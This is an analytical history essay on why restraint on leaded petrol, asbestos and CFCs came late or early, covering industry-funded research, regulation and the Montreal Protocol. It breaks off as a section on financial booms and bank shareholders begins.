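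In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that he expected leaded petrol to leave lead dust hanging in the air just above busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?*, by Rosner and Markowitz, describes how an assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected. He argued that the work might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, so the Service should rely on the industry for data. His reasoning resembles Wildavsky's later defence of trial and error, an approach that works far better for a poison that acts at once than for one that, like lead, builds up in the body.

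The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, also wrote to the chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that would make the additive. Thomas Midgley, who had led the search for the additive at General Motors, replied that the companies had considered the question seriously, although they had "no actual experimental data". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead for anyone to detect.

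General Motors expected people to distrust any study of leaded petrol it ran itself, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to run one. The first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. By June 1924 the Bureau had agreed to send its manuscripts to the company for comment, and two months later it gave the new Ethyl Gasoline Corporation the right to approve them. The Bureau's staff avoided the word "lead" even in letters to each other, in case a letter reached the newspapers. The companies had secured these terms before the public became alarmed about the lead additive, so they were not just reacting to bad publicity.

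In October 1924, five of the 49 people who worked with the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within five days, and 35 suffered hallucinations, tremors or other severe symptoms. Newspapers called the product "looney gas". Reporters later found more than 300 cases of poisoning at a DuPont plant that workers had nicknamed the House of the Butterflies because so many of them saw imaginary insects. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* puts total deaths among refinery workers at 17 or more. New York City, New York State, Philadelphia and many other places banned sales, and New York City kept its ban for over three years.

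The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that exhaust fumes posed no danger to the public. Several scientists at Harvard attacked the report as inadequate, and Cumming called a conference.

### The conference of May 1925

The official transcript is dated 20 May 1925, although Needleman and Gee give 24 May. Cumming opened by telling the delegates that no federal law would let his Service control the sale of the additive, even if it proved harmful.

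Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on poison gases during the war, led the critics. He pointed out that the dust in the Bureau of Mines' test chamber was 10% lead after months of exhaust fumes, and garages would collect fumes for much longer. Because lead accumulates, a printer or painter who could barely tolerate the lead he already absorbed might fall ill from a little more. Henderson also thought that hardly any ordinary doctors would recognise a mild case of lead poisoning. He had seen hatters in Danbury, Connecticut, whose hands shook too much from mercury poisoning to lift a glass of water, and their doctors had not known what was wrong. If he was right, a lack of reported cases was very weak evidence that leaded petrol was safe.

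An experiment by Robert Kehoe, the industry's own toxicologist, accidentally supported Henderson's fears. Kehoe put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs twice a week and left others untreated, but both groups ended up containing about the same amount of lead. He explained that dust from old cans of the additive, stored in the same room, had ruined the comparison. Henderson replied that this was just what health experts expected when people left such a material lying about.

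Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, doubted that anyone could supervise a whole country as a good employer supervises a factory. She asked chemists to find something else, and reminded them of Britain's wartime example. In 1916 British workers were coating fighter planes with a solvent that caused jaundice. About 92 of them fell ill and 12 died. Members of Parliament asked about every death, and in 1917 the government announced that it had found a substitute. Britain needed those planes desperately, which complicates the claim that visible benefits prevent restraint. But the deaths came quickly and officials could count them, which they could not do for people whom street dust might harm in twenty years.

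Other public health officials thought it unfair to ban the fuel without proof. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health argued that 27 months of sales would have revealed any poisoning, and that Ohio's cities had found none among their filling-station staff. Few people knew that Hayhurst was a consultant to Ethyl, or that he had written an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that reported "complete safety". Six days before the conference, he had written privately that he could agree with a colleague that lead had no business in the human body. But he feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions.

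Hayhurst knew of the danger and had weighed it against the benefits, as the defenders of going ahead recommend, but he kept his doubts from the people who relied on his judgement. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, whose research Ethyl had also paid for, wrote in confidence that the more he worked with the additive, the more confused he became about whether it endangered the public. He was convinced there was some hazard and wanted unprejudiced people to study it. So the uncertainty was real, even among researchers paid by the industry.

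Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50% further, and insisted that only proven facts, not fears, should stop it. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a group that campaigned for safer workplaces, answered that it had been no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed or the 149 it had poisoned.

The conference lasted less than eight hours. The Secretary of the Interior had expected it to take days, but Henderson asked to finish that evening because he and his colleagues had travelled at their own expense and were missing work. The government had no authority to pay even their train fares, while the companies could afford to stay as long as they liked.

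In the final hour, New York State's health commissioner proposed that sales stop until an expert committee had reported. Ethyl had already suspended them. Howard was inclined to agree that stopping was wise, but he objected "most strenuously" to the conference calling for it. The delegates gave way and endorsed the company's decision instead. They also asked that the investigation be funded entirely with public money.

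Production stopped for more than nine months. This was real restraint, because the makers gave up sales, and it followed a disaster, which fits the claim. But the companies had kept control of how long the halt would last.

### What a study of 252 people could show

The committee had seven members and about seven months. It compared five groups, as Rosner and Markowitz set out:

| Group | People |
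|---|---|
| City drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded petrol for two years | 77 |
| Garage and filling-station workers with unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers with leaded petrol | 57 |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

The committee found "no good grounds" for banning the fuel, provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed and used it. The US Public Health Service lists David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, among the members who signed. He had told the conference that a hazard was perfectly clear.

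The committee knew how little the study could prove. Only 134 of its subjects worked with leaded petrol outside the two factories. If the fuel had poisoned one such worker in a hundred within two years, the study would still have had about a 26% chance (0.99¹³⁴) of finding no case among them. None were children, who turned out to be the main victims. The committee warned that longer exposure might cause poisoning or chronic disease, and that widespread use might create conditions very different from those it had studied. It urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the study.

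Allowing sales while monitoring the drivers and garage workers was a defensible decision on the evidence available in January 1926, but the monitoring never happened. The Public Health Service recommended a maximum of 3 cubic centimetres per gallon and Ethyl agreed to keep to it, but nobody introduced the regulations that the committee had made a condition of its approval. Kehoe wrote that because there was no immediate danger, the industry, not the public, should pay for further studies. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and General Motors funded and ran all the research on the additive for the next forty years.

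The companies gave $130,000 to start a laboratory in Cincinnati, which Kehoe directed. He compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was natural and therefore harmless at those levels. Critics objected that the second group had breathed the fumes too. He then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village, found lead in them and in their food and utensils, and drew the same conclusion.

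A study understates the harm from lead if its comparison group has also been exposed. If lead lowers one group's test scores by five points and the supposedly unexposed group's by four, the comparison will show a loss of only one point. Kehoe had recognised the lead as contamination in the case of the guinea pigs, but in Cincinnati he took the lead in his comparison group to be natural.

His results spread widely. A British committee took advice from Kehoe and Cumming, and in 1930 it concluded that leaded petrol posed no danger to police officers on traffic duty. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission called the fuel "entirely safe" for the public and ordered a competitor to stop criticising it. For 35 years lead received almost no attention as a public health issue, while the amount that American cars released rose towards 250,000 tonnes a year.

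### The alcohol alternative

Kettering told the 1925 conference that alcohol allowed high compression without knocking. In 1921 Midgley had driven to a meeting of automotive engineers on a blend of 30% alcohol and praised it as clean and powerful. Yet in April 1925, after the companies had invested in lead, both men told the *New York Times* that science knew of no other material that could prevent knocking. The historian Bill Kovarik, who recounts this in Needleman and Gee's chapter, adds that about two dozen industrial countries were already using other additives, mostly alcohol. The US Department of Commerce had a report on these additives ready a few days before the conference but did not release it.

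In 1933 the US Navy found that petrol with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, though nobody published the result. But the lead additive made up less than a thousandth of each gallon, so a few factories could supply the whole country. Replacing a fifth of all petrol with alcohol would have required an enormous new industry, and Midgley put the cost of making alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon. Alcohol would also have taken sales from Standard Oil, one of Ethyl's two owners.

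Farmers and chemists tried to build that industry during the Depression. About 2,000 filling stations sold a corn-alcohol blend called Agrol at the same price as leaded petrol, but it cost dealers an extra penny to handle, and the Agrol plant closed in 1939. Ethyl had also restricted competition by refusing to let dealers wholesale its additive if they sold alcohol blends or cut prices. Ethyl lost an antitrust case over its control of dealers in 1938, and lost again in the Supreme Court in 1940, after the plant had closed.

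A substitute was available from the beginning, but this did not lead to limits on leaded petrol. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, calls the alternatives viable. They were technically viable, but it is less certain that they were competitive on price. Either way, the firms that controlled the fuel supply had no reason to want them.

### How lead came out of petrol

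The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While measuring lead in rocks to date the Earth, he found that lead from human activity contaminated almost everything he handled. He went on to examine ancient bodies, deep-sea fish and Greenland ice, and argued in 1965 that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their ancestors. By that account, the lead levels in Kehoe's Mexican farmers were typical of modern people but far above natural levels.

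The journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper, and he recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it. Patterson refused research money from Ethyl's representatives and then lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. In 1966, Patterson and Kehoe both testified at Senate hearings on air pollution, where the Surgeon General expressed concern about low doses of lead in children and pregnant women.

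General Motors, which had helped create leaded petrol, sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then required car makers to cut exhaust pollutants other than lead, and General Motors chose to do this with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust by passing it over platinum. Because lead ruins the platinum, the company now needed filling stations to stock unleaded petrol. Ethyl's managers regarded this as a betrayal.

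Officials at the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted a limit based on health, because engineers might one day invent a converter that lead didn't harm. In December 1973, during an oil crisis, the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all petrol in stages. It estimated that the rule would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. A full-page industry advertisement put the figure at a million.

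Ethyl and DuPont sued the EPA, arguing that nobody had shown that lead in the air had poisoned anyone. They won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. The majority held that under a precautionary law, regulation should come before the harm and ideally prevent it. It also held that the agency could consider the lead people absorbed from other sources, so after fifty years critics no longer had to prove that leaded petrol was dangerous by itself.

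Herbert Needleman published his best-known study in 1979. He collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, measured the lead in them, and found that children with more lead had lower IQs. The industry attacked the study and then Needleman himself. This evidence strengthened the case for removing lead completely, but it came too late to explain why the first limits succeeded.

Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. This was strong evidence that petrol had been a main source of the lead in people's blood, since little else about their exposure had changed so fast. The United States finished removing lead from petrol for cars in 1995.

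Germany capped lead in petrol at 0.4 grams a litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976, on scientific advice and without much public pressure, while car use was still growing. Britain received similar advice in 1971 but delayed its cuts. Europe's largest factory making the additive was in Britain, so the delay fits the prediction that producing countries resist longer. However, Erik Millstone, who wrote about the British case for Needleman and Gee's chapter, found it hard to establish how much the factory mattered. In 1981 the health and environment ministries asked for lead-free petrol but lost to the transport and energy ministries and the Treasury. In 1983, after a well-funded public campaign and with an election approaching, the government accepted the same proposal within half an hour of an official report.

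The European Community agreed in 1985 to make unleaded petrol available throughout its member states. Germany supported this because it needed catalytic converters, which lead damages, to reduce the pollution that was killing its forests. Poorer countries took longer, and in 2010 British courts convicted two former executives of the main British producer of the lead additive of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

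Small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel. A navy officer told the 1925 conference that no other fuel was good enough for his planes, and it is still difficult to find a replacement that is safe in every engine. The EPA formally concluded in 2023 that lead from these aircraft endangers public health. But a 2024 law requires American airports that were selling the fuel to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless an approved unleaded replacement is available sooner. This delay is better justified than most of the earlier ones, because an engine failure puts pilots in immediate danger.

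### Asbestos after the harm was known

Asbestos had obvious benefits. Works in Progress' *The asbestos times* describes how the fast-growing cities of the late nineteenth century burned easily, and asbestos does not burn. One writer in 1919 claimed that it could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s. Scientific American's *Asbestos Revisited* (1997) attributes the scale of the later problem to people's belief that the material was remarkably good.

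Lucy Deane's 1898 report already described sharp, glass-like particles and injuries to workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor treated a man of 33 who said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but nobody checked the story. In the same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. British factory officials looked again in 1912 and 1917 and decided they had too little evidence to act. Honest uncertainty is a possible but poor defence of these decisions, because tracing the nine dead workmates would have taken little effort.

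That defence became much weaker in 1930, at least for asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. E. R. A. Merewether, a government doctor, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, studied 363 asbestos workers. Gee and Greenberg report that none of those with less than four years in the industry had the disease, compared with 66% of those with twenty years or more. The true figures were probably worse, because the study included only people who were still working and so missed anyone who had become too ill to continue.

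The British government responded within a year. Its 1931 rules, the first of their kind in the world, required dust control in factories, medical checks and compensation. But they left out the people who installed and removed asbestos, who often breathed more dust than factory workers, and inspectors barely enforced them even in the factories. The government did not substantially revise the rules until 1969.

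The link between asbestos and cancer was harder to establish. In 1953 Turner Brothers, a British asbestos company, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. He found that those who had done the dusty work for at least twenty years had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to stop him publishing, but he published in 1955. The industry also had two unpublished American reports of excess cancers in mice.

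Most people with lung cancer smoked, which made it hard to say what had caused any one man's cancer, but comparing large groups of smokers could still reveal the effect of asbestos. Later research found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 5, smoking alone by 10, and the two together by more than 50, so a smoker who worked with asbestos had at least five times the risk of a smoker who did not.

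In the United States, Irving Selikoff, a doctor, noticed that 15 of his 17 patients from one asbestos factory had asbestos diseases. The company refused to give him its records, so he used those of the insulation workers' union. Of 392 men who had first worked with asbestos at least twenty years earlier, 339 had asbestosis, and lung cancer was seven times as common as normal. Selikoff presented his work at a conference in New York in 1964. Many of the other experts were less independent. Greenberg notes in *Hazards of unsettling the dust* that some scientists who had begun by investigating the harm became trusted advisers to the industry.

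European asbestos imports kept growing for about another ten years, until they peaked in the mid-1970s, more than four decades after the Merewether and Price study. They stayed above 800,000 tonnes a year until 1980. Many American oil refineries had used mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s, and by the 1970s most uses of asbestos had an alternative. But asbestos was cheap, because its price did not include the cost of the disease, and producers' cartels worked to slow the spread of substitutes. According to a Dutch estimate, banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

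Britain tightened its asbestos controls in bursts, after journalists made the victims visible. Newspaper and television reports from 1965 onwards helped bring about an official inquiry, which in 1979 recommended banning blue asbestos and sprayed insulation. The industry had already withdrawn blue asbestos and largely abandoned sprayed insulation. In 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a woman of 47 who was dying of mesothelioma after working for a few months at an asbestos factory. The programme contained little new evidence, and Doll criticised it as unscientific and emotional, but it prompted the government to put the inquiry's recommendations into effect after three years of delay and to tighten the dust limits further.

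The countries that mined asbestos resisted bans longest. France, an importer, banned it in 1997. Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. Kazan-Allen reports in *The Precautionary Principle* that Canada's prime minister telephoned the president of Chile to ask him not to sign a ban there. Canada's last mines stopped work in 2011, and the country banned asbestos in 2018.

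### The American ban

In July 1989 the EPA ordered a gradual ban on most asbestos products. By then American asbestos use had already fallen by more than 90% from its 1973 peak, partly because companies feared lawsuits from sick workers. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The law at the time required the agency to choose the least burdensome rule that would protect people adequately, and the judges held that it had not shown the ban met this test. They also thought it had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, such as less reliable brakes.

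The agency itself estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128–227 million, or at least $43 million a life. The judges therefore had a reasonable argument against banning the pipe. But they also required the agency to assess a series of milder alternatives before choosing a ban, which made it very hard to prohibit any chemical already on the market. The agency hardly tried again until Congress changed the law in 2016.

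In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind that American companies still imported. The main remaining users were eight chlorine plants, which the agency gave between five and twelve years to convert. Industry groups challenged the rule in the same appeals court. In June 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan the following month and left the rule in force. The ban came half a century after American asbestos use had peaked, so even if it survives in court, it is poor evidence that the United States could restrain asbestos while its use was still growing.

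### Which explanation the records support

People raised concerns about both leaded petrol and asbestos early, so inattention does not explain how either industry got started. Within thirteen months of the first engine test, a chemist, an assistant surgeon general and the Surgeon General had all asked whether leaded petrol was dangerous. Inspectors had been reporting asbestosis since Queen Victoria's reign, although doctors linked mesothelioma to asbestos only around 1960. The European Environment Agency's description of asbestos, in its 2001 preface, as a hazard that took people by surprise therefore fits mesothelioma but not asbestosis.

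The later history of lead fits inattention much better. Leaded petrol was front-page news when few people used it and almost disappeared from public debate once nearly everyone did. However, officials had also assured people that it was safe, so they may have relaxed because they trusted the experts and not because they liked the fuel. Those assurances rested on research the companies paid for. The companies controlled the evidence from before the public alarm through the decades of silence, and this timing favours the political explanation.

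The two explanations also support each other. Ethyl could dominate the research for forty years partly because no public body funded any. A public that still worried about lead would probably have demanded the follow-up study. The reaction to Alice Jefferson's story suggests that renewed attention could overcome resistance that scientific papers had failed to overcome.

There was real uncertainty about leaded petrol in 1926, and about whether asbestos caused cancer into the 1950s. But people who honestly want to resolve a doubt do not usually claim a veto over the research, withhold company records or try to suppress the results. Asbestosis after 1930 best shows that better knowledge alone would not have saved asbestos workers, because the government accepted the evidence and still hardly enforced its own rules for almost forty years.

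These histories also complicate the claim about timing. Germany and the United States limited lead while driving was still growing or fuel was especially precious, and neither had just suffered a new disaster. The most important change in the United States was that General Motors, one of the biggest beneficiaries of leaded petrol, had come to need its removal, because its converters would not work unless filling stations nationwide sold unleaded petrol. The insurers who turned away asbestos workers in 1918 also had good evidence and money at stake, but they could avoid the losses by refusing cover, so they had no need to press for a limit on asbestos.

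## Why CFCs were restrained while still profitable

Thomas Midgley, who led the search for the lead additive, also led the General Motors team that developed CFCs in the late 1920s. Refrigerators then ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs were non-toxic, non-flammable and cheap to make. Manufacturers later used them to propel hair spray, make the bubbles in insulating foam and clean metal parts for electronics. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), the chemical company DuPont had more than half of American production capacity by the mid-1970s, and nearly a quarter of the world's.

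Governments agreed in 1987 to halve the production of CFCs and in 1990 to end it, while sales were growing and users owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs. CFCs are therefore the best of the four cases for studying what makes restraint possible in a strong market. But the market was better for customers than for producers, partly because of an earlier limit.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

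The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. CFCs are so stable that they survive for decades and drift up to it, where ultraviolet light finally breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom then takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, and soon gives it up to a loose oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The damage is much worse over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of winds there traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, and that the cloud particles help the chlorine destroy ozone.

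### The spray-can ban

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and calculated that nearly all of those ever released were still in the atmosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, asked what would happen to them, and in 1974 they published the theory that CFCs would thin the ozone layer. By then the world was releasing more than 700,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year, according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*.

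Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont and other producers paid for $3–5 million of research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A DuPont spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. The company promised in a June 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. A campaign document, *Du Pont*, reports that a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman a few weeks later calling the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale".

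Consumers and their suppliers moved faster than Congress. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other big brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays and New York required warning labels. The federal ban of 1978 therefore applied to a market already shrinking. No disaster or general slump preceded the ban, but people gave up very little, because other propellants, pumps and roll-on sticks did the same job.

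The producers lost more from the ban, which left American factories able to make far more CFCs than anyone wanted. As a result, DuPont could not raise its prices faster than inflation for over a decade. European governments rejected a ban, and European firms kept selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost about 20% of the world market. The ban thus left DuPont with a less profitable product to defend and a strong reason to insist that any further limit also apply to its European rivals.

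### The stall

The National Academy of Sciences forecast that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer, so in 1980 the EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses and eventually banning CFCs altogether. DuPont helped to organise producers and users into a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, but little lobbying was needed. Most people had stopped paying attention once CFCs were removed from spray cans. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy cut its forecast to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

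DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its chemists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" with CFCs on price.

Inattention and lobbying both played some part in this stall, but the simplest explanation is that forecasts of ozone loss had fallen, and it was reasonable for governments to relax in response. But they missed the growth in other uses of CFCs. Refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam used more every year, and by the mid-1980s this increase had more than offset the reduction from American spray cans.

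Despite the stall, the EPA was still legally obliged to act, because it had formally found in 1980 that CFCs from refrigeration and other products were dangerous, and the Clean Air Act required action after such a finding. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the agency for not acting and won a settlement that required a decision by 1986. The group has an interest in stressing its own lawsuit, but the deadline was real, and American producers risked being the only ones in the world barred from selling CFCs.

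### The hole and DuPont's change of position

Governments were already negotiating when Joe Farman's team reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. Two months earlier, 20 nations had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. The hole changed the politics of these talks before researchers agreed on its cause. They disagreed for two more years about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible, but the image of a hole in the sky alarmed people as forecasts of gradual thinning never had. The hole was the kind of large, obvious trigger that the claim about timing requires, although it wasn't a disaster in the usual sense, since nobody could point to a victim.

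In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used standard models to see what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Growth of even 3% a year would double production in about 23 years, and most of the CFCs that had already escaped would still be in the air. In this case, an expanding market strengthened the argument for restraint, as one would expect from the UCLA article on technological risks.

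DuPont's managers accepted that the world should cap production at its existing level, and said so publicly that September. Maxwell and Briscoe consider this the decisive moment in the controversy. The producers understood even a cap as the first step towards replacing CFCs, because customers in a growing market will not stay with a product whose supply cannot grow.

The company still preferred a slow transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA favoured ten. It supported the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 partly because the likely alternative was a stricter American law. As late as 1988, Heckert told the US Senate in a letter quoted by BBVA OpenMind that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

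That position lasted only weeks. Research flights over Antarctica had already linked the ozone hole to chlorine. In March 1988 an international panel, whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had also fallen, by 1.7–3% overall and by up to 6% in winter. Less than a week later, DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs.

| Period | State of the evidence | Main new limit |
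|---|---|---|
| 1974–78 | A theory, with no measured loss | American ban on most CFC sprays |
| 1980–84 | Forecast loss falls from 16% to 2–4% | None of importance |
| 1985–87 | A hole over Antarctica, cause disputed | Treaty to halve production |
| 1988–90 | Chlorine confirmed as the cause; losses in the north too | Treaty revised to end production by 2000 |

These limits followed the evidence much more closely than the limits on lead or asbestos did, as one would expect if going ahead with a technology is often reasonable. The exception is the spray-can ban, which covered the use of CFCs that people could most easily do without. But good evidence cannot fully explain the restraint, because the British government had equally good evidence of asbestosis in 1930 and barely enforced its own rules.

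### How the treaty worked

The first cuts were modest. The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the century. EPA officials had said that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. Without later revisions, the treaty would only have slowed the buildup, because by that estimate annual emissions would still have been more than three times too high once it had fully taken effect.

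The Montreal Protocol required its members to review the science at least every four years, and it made the limits easy to tighten. If members can't reach consensus on faster cuts to a chemical already on the list, they can approve them by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule binds every member without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In London in 1990, the members replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. A firm deciding in 1988 whether to build another CFC plant had to consider that the limit might become stricter at any meeting and was unlikely to become looser.

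The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them and refuse some of their products that contained CFCs. A factory that moved to a non-member country would therefore lose its customers in member countries, and its remaining market would shrink as more countries joined.

Poorer countries had a fair objection, since rich ones consumed more than 80% of all CFCs and had caused most of the problem. But CFC use in poorer countries was growing quickly, so the treaty would fail without them. They received an extra ten years to comply, and in London in 1990 the rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help pay for the change. China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. The London agreement did not force producers to license their new chemicals to competitors in poorer countries,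 which protected the producers' position. Members still pay into the fund. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, announced a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

World consumption of CFCs fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001, and legal production for most uses ended in 2010. According to the Secretariat, 99.5% of all the ozone-depleting chemicals covered by the treaty have been phased out.

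### Substitutes or regulation first

If cheap substitutes made the treaty possible, CFCs are a poor model for any technology that lacks them. But the threat of regulation may have produced the substitutes, in which case a government has less reason to wait for substitutes before regulating such a technology.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had a commercial reason to support restrictions on CFCs. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few firms had the skill to make them. Suppose a company sells 100,000 tonnes of CFCs at $1,000 a tonne and keeps 5% as profit, or $5 million. If a ban cuts its sales to 40,000 tonnes of a substitute at $7,000 a tonne, and it keeps 15%, it makes $42 million, though it must first pay for new plants. Customers would hardly notice the higher price, because a $600 refrigerator that needed $1 worth of CFCs would need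 $7 worth of the substitute, which adds 1% to its price.

Without a ban, DuPont would have sold almost none of its substitutes, because customers could buy CFCs for a seventh of the price. It could therefore profit from the substitutes only if governments banned CFCs for its competitors as well.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave more credit to the treaty. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) he argued that governments had set their targets before the substitutes were ready, and that the certainty of a shrinking market persuaded companies to spend heavily on finding them. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), put more weight on what happened after 1987. Expert panels that included engineers from the industries using CFCs reported which uses could end and how soon. Governments tightened the schedule accordingly, which prompted more companies to look for alternatives.

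The history of DuPont's research spending supports the accounts of Benedick and Parson. The company worked on substitutes in the 1970s when regulation threatened, stopped when the threat receded, and started again when it returned. Between 1983 and 1986 the chemistry and the likely profits changed little, but a strict American law became much more likely. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, European producers had the same long-term interest in selling substitutes. With no such law in prospect at home, they accepted limits reluctantly, and only at levels that left room for some growth.

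DuPont also did not foresee all of the substitutes that ended the use of CFCs. Electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning, rather than wait for DuPont to invent a new solvent. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business as a result. Congress also taxed the extra profits that producers made as CFCs became scarce, and set limits on HCFCs, the less harmful but still ozone-depleting chemicals that DuPont had hoped to sell as replacements. These setbacks suggest that DuPont did not fully control the move away from CFCs.

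Overall, the evidence suggests that the threat of regulation came first, and that the prospect of selling substitutes then led the largest producer to support regulation instead of opposing it. Maxwell and Briscoe would partly agree, since they think the science, the politics and the profits were all necessary. The main difference from leaded petrol was who owned the alternative. Alcohol would have taken sales away from the oil companies, while the replacements for CFCs came largely from the firms that had made CFCs.

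### Recovery and luck

The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next assessment is due to be published in full at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's page on the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Single years are a poor guide to progress, since the 2025 hole was unusually small, while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years because of the weather. In the announcement by NOAA and NASA, Paul Newman, longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, estimated that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak level of 2000.

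However, the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators expected this use to decline and only about 0.5% to escape. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) describes an April study which found that this use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. These emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. Members tighten the treaty in response to measurements, but the WMO warned in September that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing (*Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, Arete News, 2026). At their November meeting, the members could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

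Farman thought the world had found a way out "by good fortune rather than good judgement", with nobody harmed. He was largely right about fortune but too hopeful about harm, since the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years. Fewer than half a dozen big companies dominated CFC production, so governments could bargain with nearly the whole industry at once. CFCs also made up a tiny part of the cost of most products that contained them. The damage first appeared as a dramatic hole in the ozone layer over an almost empty continent, years before doctors could have found it in cancer statistics, and a British team happened to have been measuring ozone there since the 1950s.

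It was also lucky that industry used chlorine rather than bromine, which can serve a similar purpose in some industrial chemicals but destroys ozone far more efficiently. Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that if industry had based its refrigerants and sprays on bromine, the world would probably have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

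## Whether caution falls as profits rise in financial booms

Leaded petrol and CFCs each rose and fell only once, but credit booms recur, so researchers can check repeatedly whether caution falls as profits rise. Share prices also show what investors expected at the time, with their own money at stake.

### What bank shareholders expected

Bank shareholders have good reason to watch for crises, because they often lose far more than depositors. Although 39% of American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, depositors lost only 2.7% of the money in the banking system. If even shareholders overlook the danger in good times, people with less at stake probably do too.

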